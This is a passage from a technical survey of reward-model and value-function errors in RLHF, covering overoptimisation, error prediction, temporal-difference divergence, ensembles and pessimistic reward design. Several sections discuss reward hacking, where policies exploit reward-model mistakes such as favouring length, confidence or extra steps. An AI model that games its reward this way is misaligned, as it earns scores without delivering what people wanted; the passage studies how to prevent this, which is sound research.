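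The fall in gold score rules out the possibility that the proxy is just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. With such noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies moving away from the proxy's training data, where its scores are less reliable. This explanation doesn't show that the error is structural, and at least some of it was parameter error, because more comparisons reduced it. A larger proxy also helped, but that could be due to a richer hypothesis class or to better learning from the same data.

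Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the dependence on data more closely. In their theory, the possible gain in true reward grows as the smaller of √K and √(log M), where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rewards of the rest. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M responses is expected to be at most σ√(2 log 2M) above average.

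They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted significantly worse for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

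The theory assumes no structural error but still predicts very slow gains. If every rated response is relevant to every prompt, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 10%. So if a developer collects ten times as much data and the peak true reward barely moves, they can't conclude that the reward model has the wrong form.

Both experiments also leave out much of the structural error that arises with people. A gold model gives each response a single score, so its choices contain no cycles and no differences between raters. Its mistakes also count as the truth, so if it overrates confident answers by 1 point and the proxy learns this from its labels, a policy that becomes more confident gains up to 1 point on both models. The graph then shows no overoptimisation, although people get nothing from the change. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation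 of their work, since their setting can't capture a mismatch between the labels and what people intended. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

A gold model may share the proxy's errors even if it was not used in the labelling, because both may have inherited the pretraining biases that Christian and colleagues found. Human ratings, or checks such as running the code, are less likely to share those errors.

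### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou and colleagues propose training a second model to predict where the first will be wrong. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), records the first model's errors on held-out examples and fits an error predictor e(x) to them. It then subtracts an estimate a(x) of the noise, which can come from repeated labels:

u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

For squared error, u(x) estimates the squared distance between the prediction and the truth at x. Unlike the spread of an ensemble, this includes structural error as well as parameter error, but it doesn't separate them. Without a noise estimate, e(x) alone gives a cautious upper estimate.

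The method works only where the held-out errors are informative. In the length example, held-out ratings of short answers would train the error predictor to expect a squared error of at most 0.004 from the line, but at 400 words the true squared error is about 10.6. Lahlou and colleagues also give the predictor extra inputs, including an estimate of how common similar examples were in the training data. The predictor could use this estimate to learn that errors are larger for rarer inputs, but not in this example, because every length from 0 to 100 words is equally common.

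DEUP is more promising when developers keep collecting labels. Each time the policy produces new kinds of responses, people can rate a sample before the reward model trains on them. The reward model's errors on that sample are out-of-sample errors from the edge of its training data. Retraining then removes many of these errors, so the error predictor needs inputs that describe what the current model has trained on. In Lahlou and colleagues' experiments, the response x alone was not enough. They claim only that DEUP can adapt to data slightly different from the training data, whereas a strongly optimised policy may produce responses that differ much more.

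### Measuring shared error with two anchors

Two anchors, as Afrin and Shihab showed, can reveal how large an ensemble's error is, though not where it occurs. Let e be the error of the ensemble's average score, and let η₁ and η₂ be the anchors' own errors. If all three average zero, then

E[(e − η₁)(e − η₂)] = Var(e) − E[eη₁] − E[eη₂] + E[η₁η₂].

The last three terms are zero if the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with the ensemble's and with each other. The result includes the members' individual errors as well as their shared error. In the simple model of shared and individual error, a developer can remove the individual part by subtracting D/(J − 1), where D is the expected disagreement among the J members.

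If the anchors share a mistake with each other but not with the ensemble, the estimate is too high. If both anchors share a mistake with the ensemble, it cancels out of both differences, so the estimate doesn't include it. The same thing happens when a gold model shares the proxy's errors. Afrin and Shihab therefore consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, for example when one is a program that checks answers and the other is a learned judge.

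With 80 pairs of maths answers, the paper's guaranteed limit, or certificate, was uninformative because it adds a margin for sampling error. That margin was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 1,300 times as many pairs, which explains the paper's figure of 100,000.

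### Attributing a failure

Suppose a policy has started to write responses that score well but seem bad. A developer could look for the cause in this order:

1. Collect several new labels for these responses, and ask some raters the same question twice. If individual raters contradict themselves, noise is part of the problem. If each rater is consistent but different raters disagree, a single score can't describe what they all want, and the error is structural. If they all agree with the reward model, check the responses another way, for example by running the code, because the raters may share its mistake.
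2. If the raters agree that the model is wrong, refit it on fresh samples of the original kind of data. Scores that vary widely between refits indicate parameter error. Similar wrong scores could come from estimation bias, a gap in the data or the wrong hypothesis class.
3. Train on several times as much of the same kind of data, and relax the regularisation. If the error on the failing responses shrinks, at least part of it was parameter error, including estimation bias.
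4. Add labels for responses like the failing ones. If the model corrects them and stays accurate elsewhere, its class was adequate and the data had a gap. If it improves on them only by getting worse elsewhere, change the inputs, the network and the assumed link between scores and choices one at a time, to find which of them is responsible.

In the length example, refits of the line on 10,000 short answers agree closely on the wrong score at 400 words, and adding more short answers doesn't change that score. Adding ratings of answers up to 400 words long lowers the error at 400 words from 3.25 to 1, but raises the error at 100 words from 0.06 to 0.5. Adding a squared term, which turns the line into a curve, removes both errors. If the developer had started with the curve and 100 ratings, the refits would have varied by 5.8 at 400 words, and the developer would have identified parameter error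 at the second step.

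## What is different about value functions?

A reward model learns from people's judgements, which don't depend on the model's current scores. A value function usually learns from its own predictions, because the learner may have to wait a long time to observe the total reward that it estimates. The most common shortcut is temporal-difference learning. After a step from situation s to situation s′, it moves the estimate V(s) towards the target

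r + γ · V(s′),

where r is the reward on that step and γ, the discount factor, is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. If V(s′) is too high, V(s) becomes too high as well, and so do the estimates for every situation that leads to s.

### Realisability and completeness

A hypothesis class satisfies realisability if it contains the true value function, in which case it has no structural misspecification. It satisfies completeness if updating any function in the class produces a function that is also in the class. Updating means replacing every value V(s) with its target, averaged over any randomness in r and s′.

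A well-known example with two situations shows why the difference matters. Situation A always leads to B, B always leads back to itself, and there are never any rewards, so both true values are zero. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives A the value θ and B the value 2θ. The model class therefore contains the true value function, at θ = 0.

Suppose the learner updates only A. The target for A is γ · 2θ, so a full update replaces θ with 2γθ. If γ is above one half, θ grows without limit, because each update of A also raises the value of B, which shares the parameter, and this raises the next target for A. At γ = 0.99, θ almost doubles with each update and grows from 1 to about 926 after ten updates.

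The best member of this class is exactly right, so by the earlier definitions all of the error is parameter error, yet more data of the same kind increases the error. The class lacks completeness because the targets for A and B are both 2γθ, but the model can't give A and B the same nonzero value.

Enlarging a complete class can make it incomplete. The class that contains only θ = 0 is complete, but letting θ vary makes it incomplete. Giving A and B separate parameters makes it complete again. Updating only A would then set A's value to γ times B's and leave it there. That value may be wrong, but it can't diverge. A larger network therefore makes realisability more likely but doesn't reliably fix this kind of failure.

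The result also depends on which situations the learner updates. If a fraction p of the updates concern A and the rest concern B, each round of fitting by least squares multiplies θ by γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p). At γ = 0.99, θ shrinks towards zero only if p is below about 4%. A policy acting here leaves A after one step and stays in B forever, so a learner that updated each situation as often as the policy visited it would find the right answer.

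### How far on-policy learning amplifies error

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves a more general result for linear models, which predict a value as a weighted sum of fixed features. Temporal-difference learning converges for these models if it updates each situation as often as the policy visits it, which is called on-policy learning. For any other set of frequencies, it diverges in some environment with some set of features.

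Even on-policy, the limit is usually not the best member of the class. Let V be the true value function, V* the closest member of the class and V̂ the function on which learning settles, and measure errors as root mean squares over the situations the policy visits. By Pythagoras' theorem,

error(V̂)² = error(V*)² + distance(V*, V̂)².

An update brings any two value functions closer together by at least a factor of γ. It leaves V unchanged, and V̂ is unchanged by an update followed by a refit. The distance from V* to V̂ is therefore at most γ · error(V̂), which gives

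error(V̂) ≤ error(V*) / √(1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.99, the structural error can grow by a factor of about 7. The main theorem in the 1997 paper has a looser factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at the same γ. A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with the tighter factor.

A learner can reduce the amplification by relying less on its own predictions. The setting λ controls how much it relies on them, from λ = 0, which gives the one-step target above, to λ = 1, which uses the whole observed total. The next table gives the largest possible amplification.

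| Discount factor | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 22.4 | 7.1 | 1 |

With λ = 1 there is no amplification, but observed totals are noisy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter account of their work, that many experiments found learning to be much faster with λ below 1. The choice of λ is therefore partly a tradeoff between parameter error and structural error.

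These factors are worst cases. Yu and Bertsekas (2010), in *Error Bounds for Approximations from Projected Linear Equations*, point out that the factors don't account for how the features relate to the environment, so they can't explain why good features sometimes give a large bias or poor ones a small bias. The paper derives sharper bounds that a developer can estimate from simulations. These bounds can still apply when the learner explores away from its policy and the argument above no longer holds. None of these results covers neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear model that diverges even on-policy, but they called it somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary networks can do the same.

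### Learning with slightly wrong features

So far the policy was fixed. Finding a good policy can be much harder, even with a model that is nearly right everywhere. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a learner who makes a series of two-way choices. Exactly one of the endings gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. With 20 choices there are about a million endings, and a learner with no other information has to try about half of them on average.

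Now suppose each ending's features are a random list of d numbers, scaled to length 1. In high dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles to each other. If the model's weights equal the features of the winning ending, it predicts 1 for that ending and nearly 0 for all the others. About 11,000 features are enough to keep every prediction within 0.1 of its true value. But drawing these features doesn't require knowing which ending wins, so they don't help the learner find it.

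Du and colleagues extend this construction to every situation along the way and to the values of every policy. If the features are accurate only to within δ, the number of attempts the learner needs may grow exponentially with the number of choices or with dδ², whichever is smaller. This holds even if the learner knows exactly where each choice leads.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reply that the difficulty comes from uninformative features, and that the error ε has to be judged against the number of features, d. In the example with a million endings, ε√d is about 10. An ε√d below 0.01 is enough to efficiently find an action within a quarter of the best one. Features that achieve so small an error when there are so few features must contain information about the reward.

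Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, worked out the trade-off between accuracy and number of trials for a single choice among many actions. With 1,000 features, finding an action within 2ε of the best may take at least 18 trillion trials, but finding one within about 92ε takes at most about 7,700, however many actions there are. If ε is 0.001 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action within 92ε earns at most about 0.09 less than the best.

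The method that needs fewer measurements tries a small set of actions and fits the model to their rewards by least squares. Its prediction for any other action is a weighted sum of the measured rewards, and choosing the actions well keeps the sum of the weights' absolute values below √(2d). Since each measured reward may be up to ε away from the best linear model, the prediction may be off by up to ε√(2d), plus ε for the new action's own misfit.

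Lattimore and colleagues contrast this with ordinary prediction, where the average squared error after n observations is of order d/n + ε². The first term is parameter error, and the second is structural error, which is not multiplied by d. That factor appears only when the error has to be small for every action, as it must be if the learner picks the action with the highest prediction.

For tasks with many steps, their guarantee has an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which they believe is unavoidable. This factor is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is useful only when the features are extremely accurate.

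Du and colleagues left open whether exactly linear optimal values would be enough for efficient learning. Windows on Theory's *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an account of a lecture by Kakade, describes later work showing that finding a near-optimal policy can still take exponentially many steps in that case. Realisability alone therefore doesn't make learning tractable, even when the model is linear.

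Long tasks also magnify errors in a Bayesian learner's prior. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that acts on parameter values drawn from the posterior. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the prior probability of every event is within ε of the correct one, the error in the prior reduces the learner's total reward over H steps by at most 2H²ε. The bound grows with H² because a longer task gives the learner more chances to depart from the choices it would make with the correct prior, and more reward to lose when it does. In the worst case, this quadratic growth is unavoidable.

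### Ensembles of value functions

Compounding errors are especially dangerous in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. The policy favours actions with high estimated values, including actions that aren't in the data, and those estimates then become targets for earlier states. One defence is to train an ensemble of value functions and score each action by the mean of their estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

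Most methods before *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) computed one cautious target from the whole ensemble and trained every member towards it. The paper found that this can produce value estimates that are too high, because lowering a network's target in one situation may raise its estimate in another.

Suppose the members disagree by 0.1 about situation A and by 1 about situation B, and any change to B's estimate changes A's by half as much in the opposite direction. A shared cautious target lowers B's estimate by 1, which raises A's by 0.5. Subtracting A's own disagreement of 0.1 still leaves A with a bonus of 0.4. If each member instead learns from its own predictions, the developer measures the spread in A's estimates after the disagreements have passed through the updates. That spread is √(0.1² + 0.5²), or about 0.51, if the two disagreements are independent.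 Subtracting it can never add a bonus, because a standard deviation is never negative.

The flaw isn't rare in simple cases. Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small problems with linear models and random data, and in 221 of them the shared target made at least one estimate too optimistic.

They then tested both designs on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot walking around a maze. The policy had to combine pieces of different walks to reach a goal, and it received no reward until it arrived. The scores below are roughly the percentage of attempts that succeeded in the largest maze, for two sets of recordings. CQL and IQL are earlier methods that discourage or avoid unrecorded actions.

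| Method | "Play" recordings | "Diverse" recordings |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| IQL | 39.6 | 47.5 |
| 4 members, independent targets | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| 64 members, independent targets | 72.6 | 71.4 |

Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the maze tasks, although their code differed from the new method's by only two lines. Ensembles that used less compute by sharing most of one network among their members failed under most settings. The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose the best degree of caution for each task.

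Later methods adopted the design. For example, *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to control value errors in a policy trained to try a wider range of actions.

Ensembles helped most when the recordings were varied. On walking and running tasks with a narrow range of behaviour, increasing the ensemble from 4 members to 64 made no noticeable difference. When the recordings contained only expert behaviour, the method could need an extra penalty on actions outside the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can't predict the value of bad actions if the training data contains none, and that the network architecture itself may be biased.

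Independent targets also leave shared errors in place. In the two-situation example, members that start at θ = 0.9 and θ = 1.1 reach about 833 and 1,019 after ten updates of A. Their spread is still a tenth of their mean, so subtracting eight standard deviations leaves about 185, although the true value is 0. Members that started on opposite sides of zero would have moved apart and revealed the problem. Value models copied from one pretrained network probably start out more like the first pair.

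### Value and process-reward models for language models

In RLHF the value function, or critic, predicts a learned score, so its error has two parts:

V̂(s) − true value = [V̂(s) − value under the learned reward] + [value under the learned reward − true value].

A perfect critic would remove only the first bracket. For example, the straight line scores a 400-word answer at 3.25 when its true reward is 0. If the policy always writes 400 words, a perfect critic predicts 3.25 from the first word onwards. Because the critic's predictions match the scores, comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

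The effect of the critic's error depends on λ, which PPO also uses. With λ = 1, PPO compares the final score with the critic's estimate at the moment of choice. An error in that estimate is the same for every possible next word, so it adds noise to training but doesn't favour any word. With the common setting of λ = 0.95 and no discounting (γ = 1), the final score has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, for a choice made 100 words or word fragments before the end. The critic's later estimates carry the remaining weight, so their errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. The bound of 1/√(1 − γ²) is infinite when γ = 1, so it doesn't limit these errors, although the finite length of a response does limit how far they can build up.

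Such errors may explain why GRPO, which has no critic, often did better than critic-heavy PPO in the large-batch runs by Wei and colleagues. But dropping the critic does not address the second bracket, because GRPO still relies on the learned reward, so a preference for length remains.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which gives training more frequent feedback. Developers often create its training labels automatically by having a language model continue from a step several times and counting how many continuations reach the correct answer. A reward model trained on these labels learns a value function for the language model that wrote the continuations. With eight continuations, the label for a step with a 50% chance of success has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, but this noise averages out over many labels. If the policy later learns to finish solutions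 that the original model couldn't, the scores for those steps will be too low, and more labels from the original model won't correct them.

The way a developer uses the step scores can add another error. If each step's score counts as a reward and the model overrates every step by 0.1, a solution with 5 steps gains 0.5 and one with 50 steps gains 5, so the policy learns to add steps. Rewarding the change in the score avoids this. For example, if the estimated chance of success is 0.5 at the start and then 0.9, 0.6 and 1 after three steps, the changes are +0.4, −0.3 and +0.4, which add up to 0.5. The total depends only on the first and last estimates, so it would stay the same if the 0.9 were corrected to 0.6. The first estimate is the same for every response to the prompt, and for problems with checkable answers the developer can replace the last with the result of the check.

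## What does worst-case design over a set of candidate rewards protect against?

A control engineer who is unsure of a plant's parameters can design for the worst plant in a set. Pessimism applies the same idea to reward learning. The developer assembles a set of reward functions, any of which might be correct, and scores each response by a low estimate from that set. A policy then gains little from a response that only one candidate overrates. This protection depends on which reward functions are in the set.

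### A confidence set around one fitted model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study reward models that are linear in fixed features z, so the reward of a response is θ · z. They fit θ by maximum likelihood and then construct an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂, large enough to contain the true θ with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the comparisons covered well and wide in the others.

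The method scores a policy by the lowest average reward that any θ in the ellipsoid gives it. For a single response this minimum has a closed form:

low score = θ̂ · z − f · √(zᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹z).

Here Σ is the average of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over the comparisons, κ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible, and f is the ellipsoid's radius. The square root has nearly the same form as the standard deviation from a Bayesian last layer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty, but measures coverage using the policy's responses from before reinforcement learning.

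Three inequalities explain why this works:

true(chosen) ≥ low(chosen) ≥ low(best) ≥ true(best) − 2 · penalty(best).

The first holds because the true θ is in the ellipsoid, and the second because the policy picks the response with the highest low score. The third holds because the fitted score of the best response is at most one penalty below the truth, and the method then subtracts another penalty. The loss therefore depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best response, so poor coverage of bad responses does no harm.

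Maximum likelihood alone has no such guarantee. If a poor response appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck, the fit gives it the highest score the model allows, and further comparisons of other responses won't correct this. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score has an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

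The guaranteed radius can be very large because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the scores the model allows. The factor is about 150 if scores can range from −5 to 5. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is linear in the chosen features, which rules out structural error.

### Low scores from an ensemble

Nobody can compute such an ellipsoid exactly for a large neural network, so developers often use an ensemble as the set. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The mean isn't pessimistic, because one member's large overestimate can still raise it.

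The ensemble minimum is usually more cautious than the ellipsoid method because it can come from a different member for each response. Suppose one member gives a policy's answers to two prompts scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each member's average score for the policy is 0.5, but taking the lower score for each answer gives an average of 0. In control terms, this ignores some of the structure of the uncertainty, since neither member scores both answers 0.

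The candidate rewards also need a common zero point, because one that scored everything 5 points lower than the others would always supply the minimum. Zhu and colleagues subtract the features of a reference response for a similar reason. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes a minimum over rewards implied by several trained policies, after centring each reward on examples left out of that policy's training data.

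### One formula for the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from a single expression. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for one response, such as equal weights on an ensemble's scores. As in the criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, an adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p), so the response's score is

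min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and let Q* be the distribution proportional to p · exp(−r/β). Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The score is therefore

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the penalty for changing p is so large that the adversary leaves it alone, and the score is the mean. When β is very small, the lowest of the K members dominates the average of exp(−r/β), so the score is about min r + β log K, which approaches the minimum as β shrinks. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², that average is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

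Suppose five reward models give a response scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −17.00 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the dissenting member's weight from 20% to 97%. A response that all five members score at 2 would rank below this one under the mean but above it at β = 1.

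The last row shows a flaw in the variance penalty. The score of −17 is far below any member's score, and it would rank this response below one that all five members score at −5, even though every member prefers this response. The exact formula can't cause this reversal, because raising every member's score never lowers its result.

The paper still recommends the variance penalty for small ensembles, because five scores provide little information about the rest of the distribution's shape. The variance estimate is also imprecise, with a relative standard error of about 71%. By default, the paper sets β equal to the policy's KL penalty coefficient, which can imply extreme caution. With a coefficient of 0.01, λ would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in an experiment with that coefficient. The paper acknowledges that β and the KL coefficient need not be equal.

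### Experiments with pessimistic ensembles

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model in place of human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

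In experiments that used 44-million-parameter proxy reward models to select the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but optimising its minimum score or penalising variance did not.

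In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the score. The variance among the ensemble members grew by only about 20% during training with the variance penalty, versus about 150% with the mean, so the policy avoided responses on which the members disagreed.

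These results are good evidence about errors that vary with the random seed, but much weaker evidence about structural error, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Pessimistic rules also did little better than the mean in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

Taking the minimum can also make a reward model slightly less accurate on ordinary comparisons. On RewardBench, Sun and colleagues measured an accuracy of 84.8% for the mean of five models, 82.9% for a single model and 82.4% for the minimum.

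*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* therefore combines a nominal reward with the minimum:

objective = λ · (nominal performance) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case performance).

Its reward model has five output heads on one shared network, each trained on a different fifth of the data. Each head predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward. After 800 training steps, a policy trained with λ = 0.4 had an average accuracy about 1 percentage point higher, across 15 benchmarks scored by accuracy, than one trained on the nominal reward alone. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, training on the nominal reward alone lowered accuracy from 33.2% to 31.5%, while training with λ = 0.4 raised it to 36.2%.

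Training on the minimum also beat training on the maximum on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The paper suggests that overrating an answer is worse than underrating one, because a prompt usually has several good answers, so a policy that misses one can find another.

Another test replaced the heads' scores with random numbers. The policy got worse, but less so when it trained on the minimum of five numbers than on a single one. The paper's explanation is that the minimum varies less, so it pushes the policy less in any direction. The minimum of five standard normal numbers has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single number. Some of the benefit of pessimism may therefore come from weaker optimisation rather than from identifying bad scores. Weaker optimisation can't explain all of the benefit, because the mean of five such numbers has an even lower standard deviation, 0.45, yet the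 mean generally did worse than the minimum with real scores.

### Training a single pessimistic model

A developer can also search for a pessimistic reward function directly. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes an ordinary reward model so that it still predicts the recorded comparisons but also gives a low score, relative to a reference policy, to the responses it scores highest out of 64. The candidates are in effect all the reward functions that the network can represent and that fit the data nearly as well as the original model.

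They then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often a language model preferred the policy's summary to a human one.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic model made the KL penalty unnecessary, but its best result was only slightly better than the ordinary method's. The policies and reward models had only about a billion parameters. Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee similar to that of Zhu and colleagues, again assuming that the true reward is in the model class.

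Pessimism at one stage of training may not help at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset can amplify reward hacking when the policy later learns online.

### Errors that every candidate shares

The adversary in the formula can't introduce a score that no candidate proposed, because the KL cost would be infinite. If every member overrates a response by the same amount c, then

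−β log E[exp(−(r + c)/β)] = c − β log E[exp(−r/β)].

All of c passes into the final score, whatever the value of β. The same is true of the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. If all five models give a response a score of 4, every rule scores it at 4, even if its true reward is −1. Coste and colleagues state that for the minimum to work, at least one member must not overestimate the true reward.

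The line fitted to ratings of short answers violates this condition. After 10,000 ratings, its score for a 400-word answer is 3.25 with a standard deviation of 0.035. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 3.18, although the true reward is 0. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.0006. This penalty grows faster than the score as answers get longer, but it wouldn't outweigh the reward for extra length until about a million words.

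Pessimism works much better if the model class contains the true reward. For the next table, we assume that each model's fitted parameters equal their average values and that the policy maximises the score minus two standard deviations, with a 400-word limit.

| Model | Length chosen, 100 ratings | True reward | Length chosen, 10,000 ratings | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, θL | 400 words | 0 | 400 words | 0 |
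| Curve, aL + bL² | 86 words | 0.68 | 157 words | 0.95 |

The best possible reward is 1, at 200 words. With the curve, pessimism keeps the policy near the lengths that raters have seen and allows longer answers as the evidence improves. With the line, the penalty is proportional to length, so it lowers the slope slightly but never reverses it, and more ratings only shrink the penalty. The proof for the confidence ellipsoid fails at its first inequality, because the true reward of the chosen answer is far below its pessimistic score.

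In decision-theoretic terms, these methods deal with ambiguity about which candidate is right. Taking the minimum over the candidates is neutral towards misspecification of the whole set, meaning that it makes no allowance for all of them being wrong. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* acknowledges that its method can't fully prevent reward hacking when all its heads make similar errors.

### Widening the set

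A developer can reply that the set should contain more varied candidates. Suppose the ensemble in the length example contains only the line and the curve, each fitted to unlimited ratings of short answers. The rule for combining them now matters a great deal.

| Rule | Length chosen | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 362 words | 0.34 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 249 words | 0.94 |
| Minimum | 200 words | 1.00 |

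The curve correctly gives long answers low scores, and the minimum uses those scores instead of the line's higher ones. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which member is right. Taking the minimum therefore protects against the line's structural error much more than taking the mean does.

The example favours worst-case design because one member is exactly right and the other, where it matters, errs only by overestimating the reward. Adding a candidate to the set can rule out good responses as well as bad ones. If the set also included a model that wrongly gave zero to every answer over 100 words, for instance, taking the minimum would keep the policy from writing longer answers.

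A flexible network may already include the dissenting candidate, as a parameter setting that fits the short answers but scores long ones very low. The search by Xu and colleagues could in principle find such a setting, whereas an ensemble whose members differ only in random seed might never produce one. With the straight-line model, the same search would find only slopes close to 0.8125.

An appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* examines a set of reward models built on different language models, from 8 to 177 billion parameters. Their accuracy ranged from 78.9% to 95.0%, and their average scores from about −1 to 6.7, so the researchers had to put the scores on a common scale before comparing them. They didn't train a policy on the combined set, so the benefit of doing so is unknown. The weakest model might also often supply the minimum.

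The penalty can also be based on how unfamiliar a response is, rather than on disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on a language model's typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. This could lower the score of an unfamiliar response even if every member of an ensemble would have overrated it.

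Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses to each GSM8K problem and kept the highest-scoring one. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 responses. With the penalty, it was still 81.1% at 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks unlike the predictor's training data, accuracy at 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalty, and 22.1% when they ignored the reward and chose the response with the smallest prediction error, so using the reward model's scores lowered accuracy on those tasks.

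A penalty for unusual responses can't correct an error on typical ones. If raters and reward models both overrate confident answers, and the policy already writes confidently, the prediction error will be small and the score will stay too high.

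## What protects against errors outside the set, and what does it cost?

Choosing pessimistically among candidate rewards fails when every candidate has the same error. A developer can instead limit only the size of the error and assume nothing about its form, as control engineers do with unstructured uncertainty. The policy has to do well under any reward within the limit, including rewards the model class can't represent. This covers structural error as long as the limit is right. But caution lowers the reward the policy earns, and the developer needs some basis for choosing the limit.

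### The price in the length example

The line fitted to short answers predicts a reward of 0.8125L for an answer of L hundred words, while the true reward is L − L²/4. Suppose the developer suspects that the line overrates long answers and allows for an error of up to cL². The worst case is then

0.8125L − cL²,

which is highest at L = 0.8125/(2c), or at the 400-word limit if the formula gives a longer answer.

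| c | Length chosen | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 words | 0 |
| 0.15 | 271 words | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 163 words | 0.96 |
| 1 | 41 words | 0.36 |

The limit needn't be exact, because any c between about 0.14 and 0.37 gives at least 0.8 of a possible 1. If c is too small, it gives no protection, and if it is too large, the policy writes less than the raters saw and liked.

A developer can't find a good c from ratings of short answers. The line overrates answers of up to 100 words by at most 0.0625L², but a developer who set c to 0.0625 would still get 400-word answers with a true reward of 0.

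### A penalty on the policy is a hidden adversary

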